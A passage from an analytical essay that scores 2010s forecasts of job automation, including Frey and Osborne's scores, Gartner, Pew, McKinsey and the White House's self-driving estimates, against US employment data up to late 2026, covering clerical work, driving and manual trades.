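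The new measure was an "AI applicability score", which researchers led by Kiran Tomlinson derived from 200,000 conversations people had with Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, in 2024. An occupation scores highly if people use Copilot for a large part of its work activities and Copilot does them well. The researchers' list of the 40 highest-scoring occupations is mostly jobs that involve writing, selling, programming or dealing with customers, and their list of the 40 lowest-scoring is mostly manual jobs.

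Employment in the high-applicability occupations, where AI was most useful, rose by 4 percent between 2019 and 2024, to 8.62 million, although it slipped slightly in 2024. In the low-applicability occupations it fell by about 1 percent, because they lost nearly a tenth of their jobs in the first year of the pandemic and had not quite recovered. Average wages rose by 22 percent in the first group and 25 percent in the second. But Copilot launched only in 2023, so employers had little time to cut staff because of it.

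Broady and colleagues could match 70 of the 80 occupations to Frey and Osborne's scores. The averages in the table are Broady and colleagues' own, and the medians come from their results for individual occupations.

| Frey and Osborne's rating | Occupations | Average change in employment | Median change in employment | Average change in wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 36 | −3% | −3.5% | +26% |
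| Medium risk | 18 | −6% | −7.5% | +21% |
| Low risk | 16 | +8% | +0.5% | +22% |

The low-risk group did best, which gives the scores some support, but the evidence is weak. The 70 occupations come from the two extremes of AI applicability, so the sample leaves out secretaries, bookkeepers, accountants, cashiers and most other large occupations that Frey and Osborne rated high risk. The averages are also unweighted, so a tiny occupation counts as much as one with millions of workers.

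A few occupations strongly affect the group averages. Frey and Osborne gave fashion models a 0.98 probability of automation, but their employment rose by 131 percent. Without models, average employment in the high-risk group would have fallen by about 6 percent instead of 3, matching the fall in the medium-risk group, and its average wage rise would have been about 23 percent, similar to the other groups'. Much of the low-risk group's growth came from a few occupations such as prosthodontists, the dentists who fit false teeth, whose numbers rose by 55 percent. Half of the low-risk occupations shrank, including mathematicians (down 16 percent) and journalists (down 6 percent).

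Broady and colleagues warn against reading the scores as forecasts of job losses, and they don't claim that AI or automation caused any of the changes. Their results for individual occupations are more useful than the averages, especially for clerical work.

### Clerical work

The Chicago Fed sample includes ten occupations that consist mainly of handling calls, records or routine transactions. Nine of them shrank.

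| Occupation | Computerisation probability | Change in employment, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | −51% |
| Switchboard operators | 0.96 | −47% |
| Statistical assistants | 0.66 | −40% |
| Proofreaders | 0.84 | −33% |
| Telephone operators | 0.97 | −17% |
| Brokerage clerks | 0.98 | −16% |
| New accounts clerks | 0.99 | −12% |
| Customer service representatives | 0.55 | −7% |
| Counter and rental clerks | 0.97 | −3% |
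| Reservation and ticket agents | 0.61 | +3% |

Frey and Osborne's scores succeeded mainly with occupations like telemarketers, switchboard operators and proofreaders, which lost between a third and a half of their jobs in five years while total US employment grew. The OECD had already found a similar decline in the 21 countries it studied, where employment of "other clerical support workers" fell by 13.5 percent between 2012 and 2019, the largest fall of any occupational group. But employment of general and keyboard clerks in those countries grew slightly more than the average for all occupations.

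The economist Gad Levanon (2026) found that the decline had since spread to some of the largest clerical occupations in the United States. He compared 2015 to 2019 with 2023 to 2025, leaving out the pandemic years. An occupation can shrink simply because the industries that employ it are shrinking, so he measured each occupation's growth relative to the growth of those industries.

| Occupation or group | Growth per year, 2015–19 | Growth per year, 2023–25 |
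|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | +3.2% | −4.2% |
| Information and record clerks | +0.8% | −4.4% |
| Office supervisors | +1.2% | −2.4% |
| Secretaries | −2.5% | +0.9% |
| Operations specialties managers | +4.7% | +5.5% |
| Engineers | +1.6% | +2.9% |
| Lawyers | +1.8% | +2.5% |

Clerical employment as a whole fell by 5.0 percent a year between 2023 and 2025. It fell by 4.8 percent a year after the adjustment for industry, so the decline of particular industries explains little of the fall. Many managerial and professional jobs grew faster than before. Frey and Osborne had ranked office work in broadly this order in 2013, with clerical jobs at higher risk of automation than managerial and professional ones.

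Two newer rankings, which measure how much of each job AI can affect, did worse than Frey and Osborne's scores. Levanon tested the newer rankings on 29 groups of white-collar occupations. Groups that the first ranking rated as more exposed tended to grow slightly faster (a correlation of +0.28), and the second ranking had almost no relationship with growth (+0.05). Frey and Osborne's scores may have done better here because the workshop participants considered whether machines could do the whole job.

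Levanon's explanation is that jobs shrink when they are "codifiable", meaning that an employer can specify the work and check the result without relying on the worker's judgement. If software takes over a records clerk's codifiable tasks, little work is left, whereas a manager still has to persuade people and answer for decisions. The idea fits most of his results, but he developed it with those results in front of him. It fits secretaries less well. Levanon suggests that earlier software had already removed their codifiable work, but he admits that he thought of this afterwards. Part of the reason may simply be that medical secretaries are a fast-growing occupation, as Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses in Roles Exposed to AI* (2026) points out.

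He also predicts that by about 2029 employment will be falling among claims adjusters, cost estimators, and compensation and benefits specialists. Employment had not fallen in any of these occupations by 2025. The Oxford workshop labelled claims adjusters and cost estimators fully automatable in 2013.

### How much of the clerical decline was AI

Telemarketers had the highest score in the table and the largest fall in employment, but their decline began long before the forecast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005* counted 400,860 of them. By May 2011, the bureau's count had dropped 36 percent, to 258,060. Frey and Osborne were therefore predicting that an established trend would continue. It did, and the average loss rose from about 7 percent a year between 2005 and 2011 to about 13 percent a year between 2019 and 2024.

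Language models can explain very little of the decline in telemarketing jobs. More than two-thirds of the jobs that existed in 2011 had gone by May 2023, when the bureau counted 81,580 and ChatGPT had been available for only six months. Much of the decline probably has more to do with people avoiding sales calls than with software replacing telemarketers. More than 258 million US phone numbers were on the government's Do Not Call Registry by late 2025, according to Vertical IQ's *Telemarketing Bureaus*, an industry profile, and phone companies have expanded their call-blocking services. American telemarketing firms also compete with cheaper ones in the Philippines and India.

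Offshoring could also account for some of the losses in customer service and bookkeeping, and Levanon's method cannot separate it from automation. Software is another plausible cause, since customers now solve many problems through chatbots and self-service websites, and accounting programs do much of the checking that bookkeeping clerks used to do. Some of this software is AI in the current sense, but much of it only follows rules that a programmer wrote, the kind of software Autor and colleagues described in 2003. Switchboard operators probably lost their jobs to even older technologies, such as automated menus and mobile phones.

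Customer service went from growth to decline at about the time language models arrived, which is consistent with the models being responsible but doesn't prove it. Many firms had hired heavily in 2021 and 2022 and were cutting back by 2023, and white-collar hiring slowed more widely in the same years. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), a study of unemployment claims by occupation, puts the start of the deterioration earlier. Levanon thinks AI mostly sped up automation already under way, and claims only that his results are consistent with technology as a cause.

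AI may have played a larger part in the most recent losses. Bloomberg Tax reports that employment in 18 occupations that the Bureau of Labor Statistics considers exposed to AI, which have about 10 million jobs in total, fell by 0.2 percent in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 percent. Customer service representatives had some of the heaviest losses. Nobody has yet worked out how much of the clerical decline since 2013 was due to AI, but the share was probably small before 2023.

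### Underwriters and care aides

Some of the jobs with the highest risk scores grew. Insurance underwriters, who decide whether to insure someone and at what price, topped ITIF's ranking of the scores, but their employment rose by 16.4 percent between 2013 and 2021. Recreational therapists had the lowest risk score, and their employment fell by 8.9 percent.

The underwriters' score may have been early rather than wrong. In Levanon's data for 2023 to 2025, the number of underwriters had almost stopped growing, and he mentions algorithmic underwriting as a possible reason. He expects the number to start falling. If it does, Frey and Osborne will have been right about the direction but at least ten years early, and their score would have been little help to someone choosing a career in 2013.

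Personal care aides, who help elderly and disabled people wash, dress and eat, are a worse case for the scores. Frey and Osborne put them in the high-risk group, but Coelli and Borland noted that their number rose from 1.14 million in 2013 to over 2 million in 2018. Demand for care presumably explains most of the increase, and Frey and Osborne deliberately left demand out of the scores. But the classifier should still have rated this work as hard to automate, since one of the nine ratings it used was "assisting and caring for others". Several other high-scoring occupations in the Chicago Fed sample also grew, including technical writers (up 9 percent) and sales representatives for business services (up 14 percent).

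### Whether the scores have until 2033

Frey and Osborne could reply that employment figures don't count against them, because their scores were only about what machines would be able to do within a decade or two. On this reading, software might already be able to do an underwriter's job even though insurers still hire underwriters, and the forecast has until about 2033 to come true.

The defence is sound, but it also means that the decline in telemarketers can't count as a success for the scores. That decline, which call blocking contributed to, is no more evidence that software can sell than the rise in care aides is evidence that robots can't care for people. Anyone who cites the clerical decline as a success is treating the scores as an employment forecast, and also has to count the rise in care aides as a failure.

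Waiting until 2033 to judge the forecast is also less reasonable for the highest scores than for the rest. Frey and Osborne's first wave included most office and administrative workers, and at least thirteen of the twenty years have passed. If clerical employment kept falling by 5 percent a year, it would be about 30 percent lower in 2033 than in 2026. That would be a severe loss for clerical workers, but most of the jobs would still exist. The decline would have to become much faster for the first wave to arrive on time, even in the kind of work that Frey and Osborne forecast most accurately.

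## Forecasts that named 2025: Gartner, McKinsey and the Pew experts

Frey and Osborne's forecast arguably runs until about 2033, but three other well-known forecasts from the same period named 2025. The research firm Gartner predicted that machines would be doing a third of all jobs by then, which was far off. The Pew Research Center asked almost 1,900 people whether AI and robots would destroy more jobs than they created. They split almost evenly, so there is no prediction to score. The consultancy McKinsey estimated how much several technologies might be worth in 2025. It valued automating office work well above robots and self-driving vehicles, which looks good in hindsight, but it expected several times more robots than factories installed.

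### Gartner's one job in three

In October 2014 Peter Sondergaard, Gartner's head of research, spoke to more than 8,500 IT managers at the firm's conference in Orlando, Florida. Barajas (2014), in *Smart robots will take over a third of jobs by 2025*, quoted his prediction that by 2025 a third of all jobs would be "converted to software, robots and smart machines". He argued that new digital businesses need less labour and that machines would make sense of data faster than people can.

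In its press release about the speech, Gartner (2014) left out the one-in-three figure but predicted that by 2018 "digital businesses will require 50 percent fewer business process workers" and that there would be a "500 percent boost in digital jobs." Gartner did not explain in the release how it had arrived at either number, and Sondergaard's reported remarks include no explanation of the one-in-three figure.

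The 2018 prediction is too vague to score. Gartner defined digital business as new designs that blend the virtual and physical worlds, which leaves unclear which firms count, and it never said what the 50 percent was measured against. If the prediction was about clerical work in general, it was far off. Even the worst-hit clerical group in the OECD's 21 countries lost only 13.5 percent of its jobs between 2012 and 2019.

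Sondergaard's main claim changed within four months. In Silicon Republic's *The Interview* (2015), he saw a "high likelihood" that one in three of the jobs then held by knowledge workers would "in fact disappear" by 2025. This claim covered fewer workers because it left out manual jobs, but it was stronger, since a job that an employer has "converted" might survive in another form.

The second version was clearly wrong. Clerical jobs declined, but the number of lawyers, engineers and many kinds of managers grew between 2023 and 2025, and far fewer than a third of office jobs disappeared. The first version was also wrong, unless "converted" meant only that software would change how people did their jobs.

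Gartner did better at predicting which kinds of work machines would learn to do. "Knowledge work will be automated," Sondergaard told the conference. He pointed to software that graded school essays, and expected financial analysis, medical diagnosis and data analysis to follow. Language models can now do much of this work, so his mistake was mostly about how many jobs would go and how soon. But he deserves only modest credit, because he also expected robots to spread through workplaces and homes, and didn't say whether physical or mental work would be automated first. He told Silicon Republic that programming skills were the safe haven, but programming was among the first kinds of professional work that language models did well.

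### US employment since 2013

Gartner's forecast covered jobs worldwide, but the table uses figures for the United States because it publishes detailed monthly data and much of the alarm began there. The table compares the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2014), which covers December 2013, with the 2026 edition for November, the latest month available. It also includes November 2025 because that month falls at the end of the forecast period.

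| | December 2013 | November 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People employed | 144.6 million | 163.8 million | 163.6 million |
| Share of population aged 16 and over employed | 58.6% | 59.6% | 59.3% |
| Share working or looking for work | 62.8% | 62.5% | 61.8% |
| Unemployment rate | 6.7% | 4.5% | 4.0% |

A third of the jobs that existed in December 2013 was about 48 million. If those jobs had disappeared and nothing had replaced them, roughly 96 million Americans would have been working in late 2025, instead of 164 million.

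Most of the increase of 19 million workers since 2013 came from population growth, and the share of people with a job rose by only one percentage point between 2013 and November 2025. Unemployment was also unusually high in 2013 because the country was still recovering from the 2008 financial crisis, which makes the improvement since then look larger. These figures are good evidence against mass job loss, but they don't show that automation was good for employment.

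The unemployment rate is the weakest of the four measures, since it leaves out anyone who has stopped looking for work. In the year to November 2026 it fell from 4.5 to 4.0 percent, even though about 120,000 fewer people had jobs, because the labour force shrank by 1 million. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, notes that economists regard this as the wrong reason for unemployment to fall. The economist Dean Baker says in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) that net immigration is close to zero, so the country needs few new jobs each month to keep unemployment from rising.

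Unemployment figures alone don't rule out Gartner's forecast, because they would miss people whom machines had pushed out of the labour force. The Bureau of Labor Statistics separately counts "discouraged workers", who want a job but have stopped looking because they believe there are none for them. Their number fell from 917,000 in December 2013 to 328,000 in November 2026. This count misses others who will have retired early or gone back to college after losing a job. But if tens of millions of people had left the labour force, the share of the population in work would have fallen sharply, whatever they told the survey.

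Total employment can refute a forecast of mass unemployment, but it is much less useful for testing whether machines took over particular jobs, because it only shows the difference between jobs lost and jobs gained. Had machines taken 48 million jobs while employers created 67 million new ones, the total in late 2025 would have been the same. The record for individual occupations rules this out. Occupations that lost a third or more of their workers, such as telemarketers and switchboard operators, were mostly small, and a loss of 48 million jobs would have had to include many of the largest occupations in the country.

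Employment totals also don't show what kind of work people do or how well it pays. A bookkeeper who loses her job and becomes a care aide counts as employed before and after. Average hourly pay rose by 3.0 percent in the year to November 2026 while prices rose by 3.7 percent, so an average hour's pay bought slightly less, though AI may have had nothing to do with it.

AI can add jobs in one place while it removes them in another. Rainey credits heavy investment in AI with helping manufacturing gain 13,000 jobs in November 2026. If software had replaced 13,000 clerks in the same month, the two changes would have cancelled out. A fall in hiring among only young programmers would barely change a total of 164 million workers.

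### What the Pew respondents were asked

The most widely quoted survey of the period came from Pew Research Center and Elon University. Between November 2013 and January 2014, they invited more than 12,000 people to answer questions online about the future of the internet. One question was whether AI and robotic devices would have "displaced more jobs than they have created by 2025". According to the report *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014), 1,896 people answered it, of whom 48 percent said yes and 52 percent said no.

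The 48 percent is the share of experts who said yes, not the probability they gave to net job losses. If every respondent had privately put the chance at 45 percent, all of them would have answered no and the headline figure would have been 0 percent, whereas at 55 percent it would have been 100 percent. An even split could come from people who were nearly certain and disagreed, or from people who all put the chance at about 50 percent. Pew could not tell which from the answers to its question.

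Pew's answer options were a poor fit for the views of some experts. John Markoff, who covered science for the New York Times, complained that Pew had not let him answer that it was too hard to predict, which he thought was the accurate answer. He expected a "vast displacement of labor" over the decade but noted that few people fifteen years earlier would have foreseen search engine optimisation as a job. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, said his answer depended on the meaning of "displace". He said yes if it meant getting rid of dull and unpleasant work, and he expected a shorter working week and about the same number of jobs.

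The sample was also self-selected. Pew first invited people it knew as frequently quoted commentators on technology or from earlier rounds, then several academic and activist mailing lists, and finally the list of people who followed its own internet research. Fewer than one in six of those invited answered the question about jobs. About 84 percent of the respondents were in North America. Nineteen percent called themselves research scientists, 8 percent technology developers or administrators, and a third chose "other". They knew a lot about the internet, but few had any obvious expertise in employment. Pew itself called the exercise a canvassing instead of a survey, and wrote that the results were "not projectable to any population" beyond the people who took part.

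Even a clear majority would have been hard to score. Nobody has counted the jobs that AI and robots created and destroyed up to 2025, and any net loss, even of a single job, would have made yes the right answer. A net loss of half a million could easily go unnoticed in the American totals. Pew's description of the 48 percent is easier to check because it went well beyond the question. Pew said these respondents foresaw machines displacing significant numbers of both blue- and white-collar workers, and that many of them feared "masses of people who are effectively unemployable", which had not appeared by 2025.

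### What they said about blue- and white-collar work

The written comments are more informative than the vote. Pew asked respondents how far machines would disrupt blue-collar and white-collar work by 2025. One of the main themes among the worried half was that automation had so far mostly affected blue-collar workers and that white-collar workers were next. This differs from the forecast people now remember from the 2010s, in which manual jobs go first and office jobs are safe.

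Most of the office jobs they named were clerical. Alex Howard, a writer in Washington, expected a substantial effect on the back offices of clinics and law firms, and mentioned medical secretaries, transcriptionists and paralegals. Tom Standage of *The Economist* thought machines threatened some skilled workers, such as legal clerks. They were right to worry about clerical work, though medical secretaries were a bad example, since their numbers have grown quickly. Justin Reich of Harvard also named better-paid jobs. He listed the "complex routines" of lawyers and accountants alongside those of artisans and factory workers, and predicted that "the middle is moving to the bottom" as people took worse-paid service jobs. Total employment can't refute his prediction, because he wasn't sure that jobs would disappear.

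Respondents also disagreed about which jobs were safe. Howard Rheingold, who writes about online communities, thought only the best-educated people would be able to compete with machines. Jerry Michalski, who ran a business network, thought gardening, painting and babysitting were safe because someone has to be there to do them. His forecast for those jobs has held up well. But he also listed editing, which language models now do competently, and the number of proofreading jobs fell by a third between 2019 and 2024. Stowe Boyd, a technology analyst, expected self-driving vehicles to immediately end taxi and truck driving. He cited Frey and Osborne's study, so his forecast was partly based on theirs.

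Some people in the optimistic half were probably right about employment for the wrong reason. Pamela Rutledge, a media psychologist, thought machines would be unable to provide many services because these required thinking, creativity and synthesis. Michael Glassman of Ohio State University predicted that people would be surprised by how limited AI was. By 2025 language models were writing essays and computer programs, and people were mostly surprised by how much AI could do.

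Jari Arkko, an internet engineer at Ericsson, gave a better reason. He wrote that 2025 was only twelve years off and that some of the technologies would take a long time to deploy on a significant scale. His argument was about adoption, so it could hold even if machines became more capable. Vint Cerf, one of the inventors of the internet, expected that searching Google would become more like a conversation, which it has. He also expected new technology to keep creating more jobs than it destroyed.

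### McKinsey's estimates for 2025

The McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, published *Disruptive technologies* in May 2013, a few months before Frey and Osborne's study. The report estimated the "potential economic impact" in 2025 of twelve technologies, three of which bear directly on white-collar and manual work.

| Technology | Potential impact per year by 2025 | What it would take |
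|---|---|---|
| Automation of knowledge work | $5.2–6.7 trillion | Software producing as much as 110–140 million full-time workers |
| Advanced robotics | $1.7–4.5 trillion | About 15–25 million robots in industry, along with surgical and other robots |
| Autonomous and near-autonomous vehicles | $0.2–1.9 trillion | Cars and trucks that drive themselves some or all of the time |

McKinsey built these figures from particular uses of each technology. For each use, it estimated how many workers or customers the technology might reach and how much time or money it would save them. It then valued the savings, including benefits that customers would enjoy without paying for them. The results were estimates of what would be possible if adoption went well, and McKinsey did not adjust them for the chance that it wouldn't.

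McKinsey estimated that automating office work would be worth more than robots and self-driving vehicles combined, even at the top of their ranges. It cautioned against using the estimates to rank the technologies, because it had not covered every use of each one. The order also depended heavily on pay. McKinsey estimated that employers spent over $9 trillion a year on knowledge workers and about $6 trillion on manufacturing workers, so saving the same share of working time was worth more in an office than in a factory. A technology could therefore have the highest estimated value without being the easiest to build or the first to arrive.

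Still, McKinsey based its estimate on the expectation that software would soon take on a large part of professional and clerical work, citing progress in machine learning and speech recognition. By 2025 software could draft a contract or summarise a report, while robots remained rare outside factories and warehouses. McKinsey's ranking of the work machines would be able to do was more accurate than that of Frey and Osborne, who rated most professional jobs as safe and much manual work as at risk of automation.

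The number of industrial robots is the easiest part of McKinsey's forecast to check. The International Federation of Robotics (2026), the industry's trade body, counted a record 5 million in use worldwide in 2025, a third of the bottom of McKinsey's range and a fifth of the top. The count excludes service robots, such as those that move goods around warehouses, but firms bought fewer than 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, too few to close the gap. McKinsey was right that robots would spread. The International Federation of Robotics (2025) reported that factories installed more than twice as many in 2024 as ten years earlier. But 74 percent of the new robots went to Asia and only 9 percent to the Americas, which is another reason why American employment figures are a poor test of how robots affect factory jobs.

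The figure of 110 to 140 million workers is much harder to check, because it described an amount of output, and no statistical agency measures the output of software in this way. McKinsey did not claim that this many people would lose their jobs. If a lawyer uses software to draft twice as many contracts, the software has done the work of one extra lawyer and nobody has become unemployed. The true figure for 2025 was very probably lower, since capable language models had been on the market for only about three years and most employers were still working out how to use them. The dollar figures are also hard to check, because national accounts leave out most benefits that people don't pay for.

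The top of McKinsey's range for vehicles was more than nine times the bottom. The estimate included cars that drive themselves only part of the time, and it counted the value of safer roads and of the time drivers would get back. By 2025, fully driverless vehicles were carrying paying passengers in some American and Chinese cities, but that business was worth a tiny fraction of the $200 billion a year at the bottom of the range. McKinsey's forecast can't be scored without deciding how much it is worth to a driver to pay slightly less attention for an hour, because that determines whether driver assistance in ordinary cars made up the difference.

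## Truck drivers, cooks and builders

Forecasters first underestimated and then overestimated the automation of driving. In the early 2000s leading labour economists thought computers would remain unable to drive, and by 2016 officials and reporters thought self-driving vehicles might put millions of drivers out of work. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in 14 American cities, years later than several companies had promised, but the number of US truck drivers grew between 2008 and 2019. The forecasts for cooks, cleaners and builders have held up worse, because no machine can yet do most of that work in an ordinary kitchen or hotel, or on an ordinary building site.

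### The left turn

In their 2003 paper with Autor, Levy and Murnane classed truck driving as nonroutine work that computers would hardly affect. In a book the following year, they used a left turn against oncoming traffic to show why. The driver has to judge the speed of the approaching cars, notice a pedestrian stepping off the kerb and guess whether anyone will slow down. Levy and Murnane found it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that would reproduce this behaviour.

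In October 2010, Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. In the introduction to their 2013 study, Frey and Osborne contrasted this announcement with the left-turn passage. They predicted that truck driving would "soon be automated".

Levy and Murnane were right that nobody would write down the rules of driving, but engineers instead trained programs on recordings of real driving. Google's announcement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the cars still needed a person behind the wheel and hand-made maps. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the general public only in October 2020, around Phoenix, so taxi drivers had no competition from machines for about sixteen years after Levy and Murnane made the left-turn argument in 2004.

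### Forecasts of millions of lost driving jobs

Frey and Osborne gave heavy-truck driving a 0.79 probability of computerisation. Participants in the Oxford workshop had labelled taxi, bus and delivery driving fully automatable, but had not judged heavy-truck driving directly.

The best-known official estimate appeared in the White House report *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (December 2016). President Obama's economic advisers calculated that automated vehicles might leave 2.2 to 3.1 million existing jobs "threatened or substantially altered". They listed the occupations that consist mainly of driving, looked at what else each one involves, and estimated the share of jobs at risk.

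| Occupation | US jobs, May 2015 | Share at risk (White House) | Frey and Osborne's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-truck drivers | 1,678,000 | 80–100% | 0.79 |
| Light-truck and delivery drivers | 827,000 | 20–60% | 0.69 |
| School bus drivers | 506,000 | 30–40% | 0.89 |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 181,000 | 60–100% | 0.89 |
| City and intercity bus drivers | 169,000 | 60–100% | 0.67 |

The advisers also counted about 364,000 self-employed ride-sharing drivers. Heavy-truck drivers made up more than half of the estimated total.

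Frey and Osborne gave school bus drivers a much higher risk of automation than city bus drivers, while the White House gave them a much lower one, because somebody has to look after the children even if the bus drives itself. The White House had the better argument, since its advisers considered what the driver does besides driving, whereas Frey and Osborne's classifier used only nine general ratings.

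The White House wrote that the changes might take "years or decades", because employers adopt a technology some time after it becomes possible, and that it had not counted any new jobs. The Journalist's Resource, a website that explains research to reporters, left out much of this caution. It reported that, according to the White House, self-driving vehicles would replace 2 to 3 million drivers over the next 15 years. The White House had actually counted jobs that might change, and had set no deadline.

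Car companies named earlier dates. In August 2016 Ford announced that by 2021 it would have a car with no steering wheel or pedals working in a ride-hailing service. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have robotaxis on the road the following year. Ford never launched its car, and Tesla had no driverless taxis in 2020. These are the easiest self-driving forecasts to score because each included a specific outcome and date.

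Meanwhile, the number of heavy-truck drivers rose from 1.80 million in 2008 to 2.03 million in 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and was still above 2 million in 2024. The increase to 2019 was 13 percent, compared with 8 percent for all jobs. These counts include self-employed truckers, so they are higher than the White House's figure. From 1999 to 2009, the number of truckers on company payrolls had hardly changed.

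This growth refutes any prediction that truckers would lose their jobs by 2020. It is not evidence of how driverless trucks affect employment, because no company ran a regular driverless freight service on public roads in those years.

### Where driverless vehicles run in late 2026

Waymo runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. In September 2026 it began opening to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Almost all of them have mild winters. Frey and Osborne thought in 2013 that driving in snow was nearly a solved problem, because a car could store a record of how the road looked the last time it snowed. Denver will be one of the first real tests of whether a commercial driverless service can handle snow.

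Waymo does not publish its fleet size by city. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix and more than 300 in Austin. With the smaller cities, the total is about 3,600, plus a few dozen cars in each of the newest markets.

California requires companies to report their rides, so the figures there are more reliable. Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, its busiest month there, or about 357,000 a week, according to the regulator's data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In late October, Waymo set out to add nearly 250 square miles to its service areas in five places within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

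Waymo's cars can therefore do a taxi driver's job every day across large parts of several cities, but their effect on employment is still small. Even if each car did the work of three full-time drivers, which is a generous assumption, 3,600 cars would replace about 11,000 people. The White House counted roughly 545,000 taxi and ride-sharing drivers in 2015, many of them part-time.

It is also unclear whether a driverless taxi is cheaper than one with a driver. The division of Alphabet that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). These figures don't show what a ride costs, because the division contains other businesses and Waymo is spending heavily to expand. But Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive in California, according to Hubbard. Some of this is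 unavoidable, since human taxi drivers also travel empty between fares, but Waymo still pays for the car, electricity and maintenance on those miles.

Driverless taxis came before driverless trucks, although the White House had expected trucks to account for most of the jobs threatened by self-driving vehicles. In spring 2025 Aurora, a self-driving truck company, began hauling goods between Dallas and Houston with nobody driving, at first with a single truck. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer.

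### Why driving took so long

A self-driving program learns from examples, and it has seen the fewest examples of the situations that matter most on the road. In the reappraisal they wrote after the release of GPT-4, Frey and Osborne give the example of a snowman in the middle of the road, which might never have appeared in a car's training. Engineers can create artificial scenes to train the program, but these are limited to what the engineers anticipate and their software can generate. A person who has never seen a snowman in the road still knows roughly what it is and what to do.

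Mistakes also do more harm on the road than on a screen, because nobody can undo a fatal crash the way they can delete a reference that a chatbot invented. Frey and Osborne think this is a large part of why language models spread faster than driverless cars, and that seems right. A program that gives a good answer 95 percent of the time can help someone write an essay, but that error rate makes it useless for driving across a junction.

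Proving that a car is safe takes a very long time, because human drivers, for all their faults, rarely kill anyone. American traffic kills roughly one person for every 80 million miles driven. Suppose a company wants to show, from deaths alone, that its cars are no more dangerous than that. The chance that an equally dangerous fleet would cover a distance d with no deaths is

P = e^(−d / 80 million)

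A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have about a 5 percent chance of driving 240 million miles without a death, so a fleet that does so is probably safer. A single death raises the distance required, and a major change to the software weakens the evidence from earlier miles. Waymo had passed 300 million miles by the end of October 2026 (Fraga, 2026, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*). Companies can learn sooner from minor crashes and injuries, which are much more common, but those are only indirect evidence about the worst accidents.

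Governments also had to change the law. In 2013 California and Nevada were still working on rules for driverless cars, and Frey and Osborne noted that other states would have to follow. They sensibly declined to predict how long this would take, but they used the word "soon" in a forecast that left out a large part of the timetable.

Finally, drivers also do work other than driving. Some heavy-truck drivers unload their trucks, and delivery drivers carry parcels to the door, which is why the White House put no more than 60 percent of delivery jobs at risk. Some estimates also counted very different jobs together. The Bureau of Labor Statistics points out that their figure of 3 million truckers includes delivery drivers and drivers who sell goods from their vans. Only about 1.7 million drove heavy trucks, and some of those drove cement mixers around town, not on the long motorway routes that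 best suit self-driving trucks.

By 2023 Frey and Osborne had become more pessimistic about automation than the evidence justified. They expected it to stay in structured places such as warehouses, harbours and mines for the time being, and cited driving as an example of work where the stakes were too high for it. Three years later, Waymo was giving about 51,000 rides a day on California's public streets. The driverless car industry's broken promises, which many people had mocked, would have made it easy to conclude that the cars were not coming at all.

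### Kitchens, hotels and building sites

Most other manual jobs had no equivalent of Waymo, even a late one. The table shows what happened between 2019 and 2024 to eight occupations that Frey and Osborne rated as high risk. It uses the results for individual jobs that Broady and colleagues published in the Chicago Fed study.

| Occupation | Computerisation probability | Change in employment | Change in pay |
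|---|---|---|---|
| Forklift and similar operators | 0.93 | +28% | +26% |
| Roofers | 0.90 | +5% | +25% |
| Cement masons | 0.94 | +5% | +23% |
| Highway maintenance workers | 0.87 | +1% | +21% |
| Dishwashers | 0.77 | −8% | +36% |
| Machine feeders | 0.93 | −26% | +30% |
| Painters' and plasterers' helpers | 0.94 | −33% | +24% |
| Roofers' helpers | 0.72 | −42% | +26% |

Of the 22 high-risk occupations in the full sample that consist mainly of physical work or running machines, eleven shrank, ten grew and one stayed the same. All seven high-risk clerical occupations shrank, so a high risk score predicted decline much better for clerical work than for manual work.

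Some of the falls in employment have little to do with machines. Restaurants closed or cut back during the pandemic, which alone would explain why there were fewer dishwashers. Dishwashers' pay also rose faster than pay in every other high-risk occupation in the sample except fashion models. Employers would have had less reason to raise pay if machines had been replacing dishwashers. It is more likely that restaurants struggled to find people willing to do the job.

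The drop in helpers' jobs is harder to explain. Roofers' helpers lost 42 percent of their jobs while roofers gained 5 percent, even though the helpers had a lower score and carrying materials up to a roof is no easier for a robot than laying them. Contractors may have hired fewer trainees or recorded the same people under another title, and neither would show that a forecast about robots was right.

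The Oxford workshop labelled only two building trades, judging plumbers safe but not sheet metal workers, so the scores for most builders were indirect guesses. Frey and Osborne expected prefabrication to help automate the other trades, but a contractor replacing a worn-out roof has to work on the existing house.

Some of the boldest predictions were about cooks. Frey and Osborne gave restaurant cooks a 0.96 probability of automation and fast-food cooks 0.81, although they gave chefs only 0.10. In 2012 a San Francisco startup demonstrated a machine that supposedly made 350 hamburgers an hour and would pay for itself within a year. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, some writers suggested because of machines like this that fast-food employment could fall by 25 to 50 percent by around 2030. Instead, the number of fast-food and counter workers rose from 3.2 million in 2008 to 4.2 million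 in 2018. Americans were eating out more, and restaurants still needed people to take orders, wipe tables and unpack deliveries, which a machine that makes one kind of burger doesn't do.

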